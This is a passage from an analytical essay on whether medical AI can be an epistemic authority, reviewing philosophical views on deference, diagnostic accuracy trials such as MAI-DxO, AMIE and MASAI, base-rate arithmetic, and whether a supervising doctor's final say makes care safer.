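Otherwise she defers, which brings the view much closer to preemption than its name suggests. The medication list is a reason to hold back, but her own reading of the scan counts only if she is "comparably reliable", and Lange doesn't say how close to the software's reliability hers has to be. If 84 percent is comparable to 90, she suspends deference whenever they disagree, so the software never settles a disagreement. If it isn't, her reading never makes a difference. Neither result seems right, because how much her reading should count depends on how common clots are and on whether she and the software make the same mistakes.

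Lange accepts that few current systems would qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks on its reliability and some way for users to notice when an exception applies. Narrow imaging systems come closest.

### Whether an expert has to understand

In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue against the idea that accuracy makes an expert. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the intellectual abilities of the person who has it. On their account, an expert must have a relation to understanding that AI systems lack. Kerasidou and Kerasidou summarise understanding as recognising that something is true, appreciating why its truth is significant, and being able to act on it. A classifier that outputs "clot, 0.91" does none of these things. However, a human who successfully makes the software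 part of her own thinking can form a hybrid with it, and Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue that this hybrid is what should be trusted.

Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, think that image-recognition systems appear to have some understanding of objects and scenes. Even if machines have none, doctors could still have reason to believe them, just as they believe thermometers, which don't understand fever. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, similarly argue that AI can be a source of epistemic authority whether or not it is an expert. They also see no reason why a scientific instrument can't also be an expert. Even Ferrario, Facchini and Termine allow AI a weak authority in certain contexts, according to IBME's *New Publication*, a summary from a bioethics institute in Zurich.

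So the objection may well show that a classifier is not an expert, but it doesn't show that the radiologist should disbelieve the classifier. Understanding still helps a radiologist notice when the usual rules have stopped working. A radiologist who knows how blood flow and movement affect a scan may realise that an image is too odd to interpret, while a classifier without a special safeguard will score it like any other.

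### Causes and correlations

Kerasidou and Kerasidou object to the method by which AI systems reach their outputs. They start from Dylan Popowicz's view that doctors have authority because they have mastered a good method of inquiry, not because they have special personal access to the truth. Medicine forms and tests hypotheses to find causes, whereas machine learning looks for correlations in large amounts of data, and its results may not hold elsewhere. They conclude that as long as the aim of medicine is to learn why something is so as well as what is so, AI can't be an authority in it and should remain one of the doctor's tools.

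They acknowledge that doctors often act without knowing causes, but answer that medicine tries to fill such gaps, for example with randomised trials. Following Alvarado, they add that someone who accepts something merely because it works has a practical reason for accepting it, not a reason to think it true.

That last step seems wrong for diagnosis. The question "Is there a clot?" is about whether something is there, not why. If a pattern in scans nearly always occurs with a clot, the pattern is evidence that there is one, and evidence is the kind of reason that bears on truth. Randomised trials are also hard to reconcile with the argument, because a trial can show that a drug makes patients better without showing how. Kerasidou and Kerasidou themselves note that evidence-based medicine puts trials at the top of its hierarchy of evidence and reasoning about mechanisms at the bottom.

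The objection is much stronger when someone uses a prediction to choose a treatment. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than competing models but ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The correlation was real, because hospitals typically sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their risk of dying. A doctor who sent them home because of this prediction would have removed the care that kept their risk low. She could believe the prediction for patients who receive the usual care and still not know what would happen if she changed that care.

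### Verdicts that nobody can question

When two experienced physicians disagree, they can explain their reasoning and perhaps find each other's mistakes. An algorithm can't adequately justify its reasoning this way, a concern that the systematic review *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* reports from the literature. An image classifier combines pixel values using a vast number of numerical weights, and a radiologist could read every weight without learning why a particular scan scored 0.91. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* calls this inference opacity and distinguishes it from training opacity, where experts can't say how the training data led to those weights.

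Developers sometimes add a second program that explains the first, for instance by colouring the parts of the scan that affected the score most. Durán and Jongsma point out that the radiologist then needs a reason to trust the second program. If nobody can follow its workings either, it raises the same problem as the first. Pesapane and Sardanelli (2025), in *Keeping AI in medicine and radiology within the framework of scientific method*, add that such explanations use human clinical concepts, while the model may have relied on something that no human would recognise, whether valid or spurious. Likewise, the reasons a chatbot writes out may not be what produced its answer.

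The best-known reply is London's, from 2019. As Kerasidou and Kerasidou report it, how software surpasses doctors is no more mysterious than how lithium stabilises mood, and being able to produce a result matters more than being able to explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and a radiologist can't fully explain how she recognises a clot. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until a series of trials showed that this was false.

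This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a belief needs an explanation behind it, but a weaker one to someone who wants to question a verdict in order to catch errors. If a radiologist's colleague says she called a scan abnormal because of a dark streak, and the radiologist knows the patient moved at that moment, they have found a mistake before anyone treats the patient. Nobody can question the classifier this way. But its track record already includes the errors that questioning would have caught, so it should be compared with radiologists who are free to consult each other. If the classifier still does better, its opacity is a drawback but doesn't make its verdicts less credible than theirs.

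Durán and Jongsma give the positive case. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that people may justifiably believe a system's results if a reliable process produced them, even if no one can follow the process. In their example, medical staff may trust the chemotherapy dose that a program calculates because the program is reliable. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the program:

- developers compare its outputs with known solutions and with experimental data;
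- they check whether a result is only an artefact of the way they built the model;
- users look at its history of successes and failures;
- experts judge its results.

Formally, they require only that a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that got lucky the first time. This requirement is weak, since a mediocre classifier also meets it. They are also somewhat inconsistent about transparency. They say that computational reliabilism doesn't require it, but later call it necessary, though insufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable. Neither problem undermines their central claim that a doctor can have good evidence that a process is usually right without knowing how it works.

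Some patients may want more than a credible verdict. *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making* reports Chan's argument that a doctor who can't explain a decision may fail to treat a patient with respect, even when the software is reliable. That could be true, but it concerns how to treat people and gives no reason to doubt, for example, that a clot the software has found is there.

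### The same classifier in two hospitals

The radiologist in the first hospital can judge whether to believe the flag from the hospital's years of follow-up, which include scans that the software flagged and a radiologist cleared, but not from the overall figures of 90 and 84 percent. If most of those patients had a clot, she should believe the flag when her own reading of the same scan is her only reason to doubt it. The software's opacity doesn't change this, for the reasons given by London and by Durán and Jongsma. If she also knows that the patient takes blood thinners, it would be a mistake to ignore this, as Zagzebski's rule requires. Constantin and Grundmann's reasoning and Lange's exceptions both let her use it.

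The views that deny AI any real authority give her little help. Kerasidou and Kerasidou would call the classifier a tool, but doctors routinely believe tools with good records, including the machine that measures potassium. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine would have her trust the combination of herself and the software. The hospital has measured her and the software separately but has no record for the combination, which could do worse than the software alone if she overrules it in the wrong cases.

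Now another hospital installs the same classifier, but its scanner is a different model and its patients are older. The 90 percent figure described the classifier's performance with the first hospital's scanner, staff and patients. The comparison with lithium does not hold here, because a lithium tablet is the same drug in every hospital, even if patients respond to it differently. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatment, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

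Preemption gives the radiologist no way to find out whether the classifier is an authority in the new hospital. A defender can correctly reply that nobody has to defer until this is known. Lange's procedure is more useful because, under it, she withholds deference when a question falls outside the validated field. Kerasidou and Kerasidou explain that moving a classifier to a new hospital is risky because a correlation learned in one setting may not hold in another. A radiologist who changes hospitals can also make new mistakes, but she may notice unfamiliar streaks on the images and ask a technician about them.

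The software's record at the first hospital is still a good reason to test it at the new one. The new hospital can run it without showing anyone its flags and check the results against later tests. If it gets 86 of the first 100 scans right, its true accuracy there could plausibly be anywhere from about 78 to 91 percent. That range includes both the 90 percent from the first hospital and the 84 percent of its radiologists, so the test hasn't yet shown whether the software is better than they are. Until the hospital has many more cases, a radiologist there can treat a flag as a good reason to look at the scan again, but not as a reason to abandon her own reading. The same will apply at the first hospital when it replaces its scanner.

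## What trials show about AI accuracy, and what accuracy leaves open

Before a hospital tests an AI system on its own patients, it usually has only published studies to judge the system by. By late 2026, many of these studies had reported that AI systems diagnose better than doctors. The best-known comparisons used written case reports or actors playing patients. Studies with real patients had more mixed results.

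### Written cases and actors

Since 1923 the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published case conferences from Massachusetts General Hospital. In each one, an expert reads about a puzzling real patient and argues for a diagnosis, and the article then gives the answer. In *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3 the text of 377 recent cases. The model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of cases and among its top ten in 84 percent.

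The doctors' scores in this comparison, 24 percent for the first choice and 45 percent for the top ten, come from an earlier study that used a different test from o3's. In that study, which appears to be *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), 20 internists worked on 302 conference cases and could search online. Emanuel and colleagues, who argue that AI alone may soon outperform doctors who supervise AI, use a lower figure of 15.9 percent, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). This may be the doctors' score without a search engine. Another language model marked o3's answers, and in a check its marks matched physicians' marks 86 percent of the time. These weaknesses probably can't explain a 36-point gap, so o3 seems better than a general internist at this kind of puzzle.

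But o3's accuracy depended heavily on how much of the case someone had already written up. When it had only the images and tables, it ranked the correct diagnosis first in 19 percent of cases. Each patient's story had about eight events on average, and when o3 had only the first, its list of diagnoses included the correct one in 27 percent of cases.

When Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) revised the paper as *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, they added 72 patients whose doctors had referred them to the US Undiagnosed Diseases Network. For this test, their system, CaBot, used a newer OpenAI model and read only the referral letters. Its first choice was right for 35 of the 72 patients, or 49 percent, but some letters already mentioned the diagnosis. Among 26 cases whose letters did not, its first choice was right for six, or 23 percent. For 46 of the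 72 patients, the answer counted as right was only the network's leading hypothesis.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, made the journal's cases more like consultations. In Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another chooses tests, and the other three look for contrary evidence, hold down costs and check the panel's work. The panel starts with two or three sentences about the patient and has to ask for everything else. A separate model with access to the case file answers, and it makes up a plausible result if the panel orders a test that the file doesn't mention.

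Twenty-one generalist doctors from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, tried the 56 newest cases in the same way. They were right in 20 percent of cases, at an average cost of $2,963 per case for visits and tests. MAI-DxO was right in 80 percent of cases at about $2,400 per case, or in 85.5 percent at $7,184. Those MAI-DxO figures cover all 304 cases in the collection, but it did about as well on the newest 56.

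The doctors worked alone, and the researchers barred them from search engines and other online references because the answers were on the internet. The ban was reasonable, but it means the 20 percent measures how well generalists do from memory on cases they might normally send to a specialist. Even so, the best of them reached only 41 percent.

One case involved a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. The patient admitted this in response to a direct question from MAI-DxO, which reached the right diagnosis at a cost of $795. On its own, o3 treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The direct question worked partly because the simulated patient always tells the truth, and a real patient might have denied it.

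Google tested its conversational system, AMIE, on actors who played patients. Medical Economics reports that in 159 simulated consultations, physicians approved of how AMIE drew out the patient's complaint in 97 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for the doctors. AMIE also chose appropriate treatment in 90 percent of cases, compared with 37 percent for primary care physicians, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). These gaps are large, but an actor who has learned a case is probably easier to question than a worried patient.

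### Real records and real patients

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, used the records of 76 emergency department patients at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They gave two attending physicians and o1, an OpenAI model older than o3, the same text from three points in each patient's stay. Two other physicians marked the resulting lists of diagnoses without knowing which came from the model. The table shows how often each list included the right diagnosis or something very close.

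| Point in the stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

This is better evidence than the journal cases because nobody had tidied the records for teaching, and the model and the physicians worked from the same information. The model's lead was statistically significant at the first two points but not at admission. But the physicians could not see or hear the patients, as they normally would, and the two graders agreed on the score only 54 percent of the time. The researchers also acknowledge that emergency doctors often need to decide who needs treatment at once and where to send each patient, rather than find the exact diagnosis.

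*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) later tested AMIE with real patients who had booked an urgent care visit at a Boston primary care clinic. Each patient described their problem to AMIE in a text chat up to five days before the visit, while a physician watched and could stop the chat. The patient's own doctor then received the transcript, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. Of the 100 patients who finished a chat, 98 attended their appointment.

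Eight weeks later, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the medical records and settled on a final diagnosis for each patient. That diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion in 56 percent of cases, among its first three in 75 percent and among its first seven in 90 percent. No supervisor had to stop a chat. The version published in The Lancet reports one hallucination and five cases in which a supervisor clarified something, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that one clinician worried AMIE had made a patient anxious by listing lymphoma as a possibility.

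AMIE no longer had a large lead over doctors. Physicians who did not know the source rated its diagnoses and the safety of its plans about as highly as those of the clinic's doctors, but rated the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. The comparison was unequal in both directions, because AMIE could not examine patients and did not have the full medical record, while many of the doctors had read AMIE's suggestions before they saw the patient.

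AMIE's list may also have influenced the final diagnoses used to measure its accuracy. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in those cases than in the 46 with a confirming test. This could be because clinicians followed its suggestions, or because illnesses that need no test are easier to diagnose.

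The study had no comparison group of patients who saw a doctor without AMIE, so it can't show whether AMIE improved care. Google plans a trial across the US comparing visits with and without the chatbot, according to a Vietnamese news report, Báo Mới's *Thử nghiệm chatbot AI hỗ trợ bác sĩ*.

Tests of newer models aren't necessarily more realistic. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with eight physicians on 150 invented Polish-language cases, and calls for a trial in ordinary clinics. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) involves people with real appointments, but it compares a structured AI agent with a plainer chatbot, not with a doctor.

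### Trials that measured care

The strongest evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard screening or to AI-supported screening, in which commercial software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

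*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) gives the final results on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were found before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. They are a good test because they depend mainly on later outcomes, not expert labels. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026). AI-supported screening also detected 29 percent more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and ecancer reports no higher rate of false positives.

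AusDoc's headline overstates the result. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 interval cancers, and a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was worse than standard screening by more than a set margin, and it wasn't. Some findings do hint at a real benefit. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026), for example, reports 16 percent fewer invasive interval cancers. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports letting software decide how many radiologists look at an image, but not whether a woman has cancer.

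Researchers tested a language model in ordinary primary care at Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers there see patients on their own, much as nurse practitioners do. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check their notes as they type. An earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

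The randomised trial *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed in 2.2 percent of visits with the AI tool and 2.0 percent without it, according to ReachMD, although documentation and treatment planning improved.

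The tool improved what clinicians wrote and planned but made no measurable difference to whether their patients got better. This may be partly because treatment failed for few patients in either group. If the tool had prevented one failure in ten, the failure rate would have fallen only from 2.0 to 1.8 percent, and the trial was probably too small to detect that change.

Some benefits may also take longer than 14 days to appear. Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. If missed, the defect might not have caused trouble within two weeks. The trial doesn't show how common such cases are.

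Test scores fell most when members of the public had to use the software themselves. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the UK for a study with ten medical scenarios, in which participants had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do. Some got help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked. The models identified a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time when given the scenarios directly, but people using them did so less than 34.5 percent of the time, no better than the control group.

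The models had the same medical knowledge in both tests, so the loss must have happened in the conversation. People may leave out details that a written scenario would include, or fail to pick the right suggestion out of a long reply. In a University of Oxford news release quoted by mivision (2026), senior author Adam Mahdi said that AI systems need testing with diverse, real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials.

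A chatbot built for the purpose may avoid much of this loss. In a Chinese trial, 2,400 adults with no medical training used either LungDiag, a chatbot that adds specialist knowledge of lung disease to GPT-4o, or a web search. The LungDiag group answered 81.2 percent of the diagnostic questions correctly and the search group 54.5 percent, according to *دراسة حديثة* in the Saudi newspaper Okaz. The scores were only 53.4 and 47.1 percent on how urgently the patient needed care. These cases were also hypothetical, and a person with a real illness may care more about whether to go to hospital tonight than about the name of the disease.

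### What a positive result means for one patient

An AI system that is as accurate with real patients as it was in tests may still give an unreliable verdict in a particular case, because the share of its positive results that are right depends on how common the disease is, as with the lung clots in the first section. Suppose a screening clinic and a specialist clinic each use a system with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity on 10,000 people. In the screening clinic, where 1 percent are ill, 90 of the 585 positive results are right, or about 15 percent. In the specialist clinic, where 20 percent are ill, 1,800 of the 2,200 positive results are right, or about 82 percent.

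In general, if *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the share of people who are ill, the share of positive results that are right is

*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

Overall accuracy does not show this difference. The system gives the right answer for 95 percent of people in the screening clinic and 94 percent in the specialist clinic, so it looks slightly better in the screening clinic, where most of its positive results are wrong. Software that told everyone in the screening clinic they were healthy would be 99 percent accurate but would miss every person who was ill.

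The system's negative results are much more reliable. Only ten of the 9,415 people it clears in the screening clinic are ill, compared with 200 of the 7,800 it clears in the specialist clinic, or about one in 39. A screening clinic could therefore reasonably trust the system to rule out disease in most people, but not to start anyone's treatment. MASAI fits this pattern, since a high score brought in a second radiologist and did not count as a diagnosis.

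For some systems, nobody can do this calculation. Microsoft tested MAI-DxO on 304 cases, and every patient had a disease notable enough to publish. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure false positives, so the system's 80 percent accuracy doesn't show how often it would diagnose something serious in a person with an ordinary headache.

### Patients and errors that the averages hide

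The Boston AMIE study left out many patients a clinic has to treat. It excluded pregnant patients, those with mental health complaints, those who might need emergency care and anyone whose medical record did not list English as their main language. Participants also needed a computer or another device that wasn't a phone. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits, but about half of the participants were under 50. These limits are sensible in a first safety study, but they leave AMIE's accuracy with the excluded patients unknown.

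Two people had to leave the study partway through their chats because they wanted to talk about something other than the reason they had given for the appointment. One had a concern related to pregnancy and the other a mental health problem. Doctors learn to expect this because patients do it often, but written test cases usually start with the right complaint.

Results may also differ between health systems. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, one of the Penda researchers says the findings need checking in richer countries, where care is already better. MASAI's reduction in reading work is relative to screening by two radiologists, so a country that normally uses one could not expect the same saving.

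The software can change too. Halfway through the Boston study, the chats became slow, so the researchers replaced the model behind AMIE, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality, but AMIE's 56 percent is an average over two versions. Penda's tool and the models in the study by Bean and colleagues are also old by late 2026 standards. Newer models would probably have more medical knowledge, but it is less clear that they would get more of the relevant facts from a patient.

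Errors would be easier to manage if systems reported lower confidence when they were wrong. If a badly calibrated system reports 90 percent confidence in every diagnosis, right or wrong, doctors can't use the score to pick out the mistakes.

AMIE may have this problem. Brodeur and colleagues tracked the probabilities it assigned to diagnoses during each chat, and its uncertainty fell by a similar amount whether or not its final list was correct. This is weak evidence, because physicians judged that only ten of the 98 final lists missed the diagnosis. Doctors are not a very high standard for estimating probabilities either. In the same paper as the emergency department study, Brodeur and colleagues found that 553 medical practitioners' estimates of the probability of disease varied much more widely than o1-preview's.

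Average scores also don't show who is more likely to be right when a doctor and an AI system disagree. At triage in the emergency department study, o1 diagnosed 51 of the 76 patients correctly and the first physician diagnosed 42 correctly, but the published averages don't show how much those two groups of patients overlapped. If the physician was right only when o1 was too, there were nine patients for whom just one of them was right, and it was o1 every time. The physician could then only have made o1's diagnoses worse by overruling it. If the groups overlapped as little as possible, there were 59 such patients, and the physician was right for 25 of them. A physician who knew when to overrule o1 could then have corrected all 25 of its mistakes.

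## Whether a doctor's final say makes care safer

The usual policy on medical AI is that the AI advises and the doctor decides. This assumes that doctors are reasonably good at knowing when to overrule the AI, so they can correct many of its mistakes while adding few of their own. The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that software should assist a physician's judgement, and the American College of Physicians takes a similar position, according to Medical Economics. "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop," John Whyte of the AMA said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

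People who say that doctors and AI work best together could mean that AI improves doctors' decisions or that doctors improve the AI's. The doctor's final say is a safeguard only if the second claim is true. If it is false, doctors might still deserve the final say, but for reasons other than accuracy.

### The case against the supervising doctor

In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel published an essay in JAMA with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, titled *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* Their argument has two premises:

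1. On several of medicine's cognitive tasks, AI alone is already better than doctors alone, or soon will be.
2. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone at a task, it is also better than people working with AI.
3. So on those tasks, a doctor who supervises the AI will probably make care worse.

Emanuel and his co-authors expect that by 2030 AI will be ready to do alone some of the work of taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They make an exception for radiology, epocrates reports, because AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians there.

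Two of the four have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and his father Vinod has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. That's a poor defence of the practice, but the four base their argument on published studies that anyone can check.

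Most of the evidence for the first premise comes from written cases and actors, like the comparisons in the last section. Emanuel concedes this in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026) and says that the lack of regulatory, liability and payment rules holds back trials in real clinics. That may well explain why the evidence is missing, but the cardiologist Eric Topol was still right to comment that the claim "remains unproven".

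In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. However, the trial had only 32 patients, and doctors can write down the rules for adjusting insulin more completely than those for most other decisions.

*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler to Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. Wachter agrees with them that AI will often beat doctors when given a curated set of facts. But he doubts that patients can supply those facts, and cites the British study in which people using chatbots did no better than a control group. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the participants were describing somebody else's case. When a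 scenario described the worst headache of a person's life, for instance, a participant might type only "bad headache".

The JAMA essay then cites a study by Zeltzer of 461 real visits. An AI system questioned each patient in a structured chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to that recommendation then saw the patient, and the physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. This is closer to a test of supervision than studies in which actors play the patients. But the physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations, and the study compared recommendations, not patients' later health. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, makes the same point about outcomes against the JAMA essay as a whole. He argues that hospitals have spent decades learning that better scores on measurable steps need not mean better care, and he cites the Kenyan trial in which AI improved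 clinicians' notes but not the rate of treatment failure.

### What happens when people work with AI

The main evidence for the second premise comes from a 2024 paper by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* combined the results of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical, that had measured people alone, AI alone and people with AI on the same task. To compare results across different tasks, it used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

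On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance (*g* = −0.54), as Emanuel and his co-authors claim.

In a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, an AI system was right 73 percent of the time both when spotting fake hotel reviews and when classifying pictures of birds. People spotting fake reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with AI. People classifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. This would explain both results, but they did not test it.

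These experiments mostly predate large language models. In October 2026 the same team published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They found a similar pattern across 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the team checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures deserve some caution. The second result is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself.

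The second premise goes further than this evidence in one respect. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Medicine usually works this way, so the result counts against the usual policy. But it provides little evidence about arrangements in which the person and the AI do different parts of the job, which only three of the 106 experiments tested. In the 2026 update, combinations with some division of labour did better than the others, although Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and recommend controlled experiments.

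Emanuel and his co-authors also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which doctors with AI did not outperform AI alone. This does not establish the premise that doctors reduce the AI's accuracy, since they may have had no effect on it.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 helps doctors make diagnoses. Fifty US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the rest had only the references. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in marked both the reasoning and the final diagnosis. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working without a doctor scored 92 percent.

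The doctors never received GPT-4's finished answers, so the result doesn't show that they saw the right answers and rejected them. They typed their own questions into a chatbot, and nine of the 25 doctors in that group had used one at most once before. The researchers wrote the prompts for GPT-4 alone, after much refinement. Poor questions could explain why the doctors did worse than GPT-4 alone as well as stubbornness could, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested neither explanation. Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to argue for AI diagnosis without oversight, because clinicians had selected and summarised the facts in every case.

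Doctors did somewhat better in other trials. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered questions about what to do next for five written cases, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors with AI did about as well as the AI alone, but the study was too small to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction. So the medical evidence that doctors worsen the results of an AI that outperforms them is weaker than the JAMA essay suggests, but there is also hardly any evidence that they improve those results.

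### The arithmetic of overruling

Suppose an AI system answers a yes/no question correctly for 95 percent of patients and a doctor answers it correctly for 80 percent, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 patients:

- both are right about 760;
- only the AI is right about 190;
- only the doctor is right about 40;
- both are wrong about 10.

The doctor and the AI disagree about 230 of the 1,000 patients, and the AI is right about 190 of those. If the doctor always defers to the AI, the pair is right about 950 patients, or 95 percent. If she overrules the AI in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she is right in 115 of the 230 on average, and the pair's accuracy falls to 87.5 percent. To do better than the AI alone, her final decision must be right in more than 190 of the 230 disagreements.

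In general, if the AI is right with probability *a* and the doctor with probability *d*, the AI's share of correct answers when they disagree is

*a*(1 − *d*) / (*a*(1 − *d*) + *d*(1 − *a*)).

This share rises as the AI improves. Emanuel gave Southwick the example of an AI that is right 99.9 percent of the time. It would be right in 99.6 percent of its disagreements with the same doctor, so nearly every correction the doctor made would be a mistake.

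Treating the doctor's and the AI's errors as independent is a simplification. If the doctor also made every one of the AI's mistakes, the two would disagree about 150 patients, and the AI would be right about all of them. If they never erred on the same patient, they would disagree about 250, and the AI would be right about 200. On these accuracy figures, the AI is right in at least 80 percent of disagreements.

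The 83 percent threshold is easier to meet than it sounds, because a doctor who never overrules the AI already ends up on the right side 83 percent of the time. She can do better by overruling it in a few cases, if she is right in more than half of them. If she overrules the AI about 20 patients and is right about 12, she corrects 12 errors and introduces eight, and the pair is right about 954 patients. The argument against supervision is therefore an argument only against overruling the AI without a good way to choose the cases.

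### When the doctor knows something the AI was not told

One way for a doctor to choose when to overrule the AI is to use information it lacks. Suppose they are judging whether a shadow on a chest X-ray is pneumonia, and the doctor sometimes has an older X-ray from another hospital that the software never received. The older X-ray supports her view in 16 of the 40 disagreements in which she is right, and in eight of the 190 in which the AI is right. She is therefore right in 16 of the 24 disagreements in which it supports her. If she overrules the AI only in those 24 cases, the pair is right about 958 patients.

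That is a modest gain, but the same doctor would have lost 75 correct diagnoses by overruling at random. If the software accepts older images, she can add this one and run it again instead of overruling it, and the disagreement may disappear.

Some information is hard to enter in a form. Jolene Ackerson, a consultant who used to work as a physician assistant in a neurological intensive care unit, recalls in Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* (2026) that more than once the scans and scores showed no change in a patient, but she sensed that something was wrong. She acted on it each time, and believes that following the data would have led to a different outcome. She may have noticed a change in a patient's face or movements that no instrument had recorded. But she doesn't say how many of her hunches were wrong, and people tend to remember the ones that were right. A hospital could check how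 reliable such hunches are by recording them all and how each turned out.

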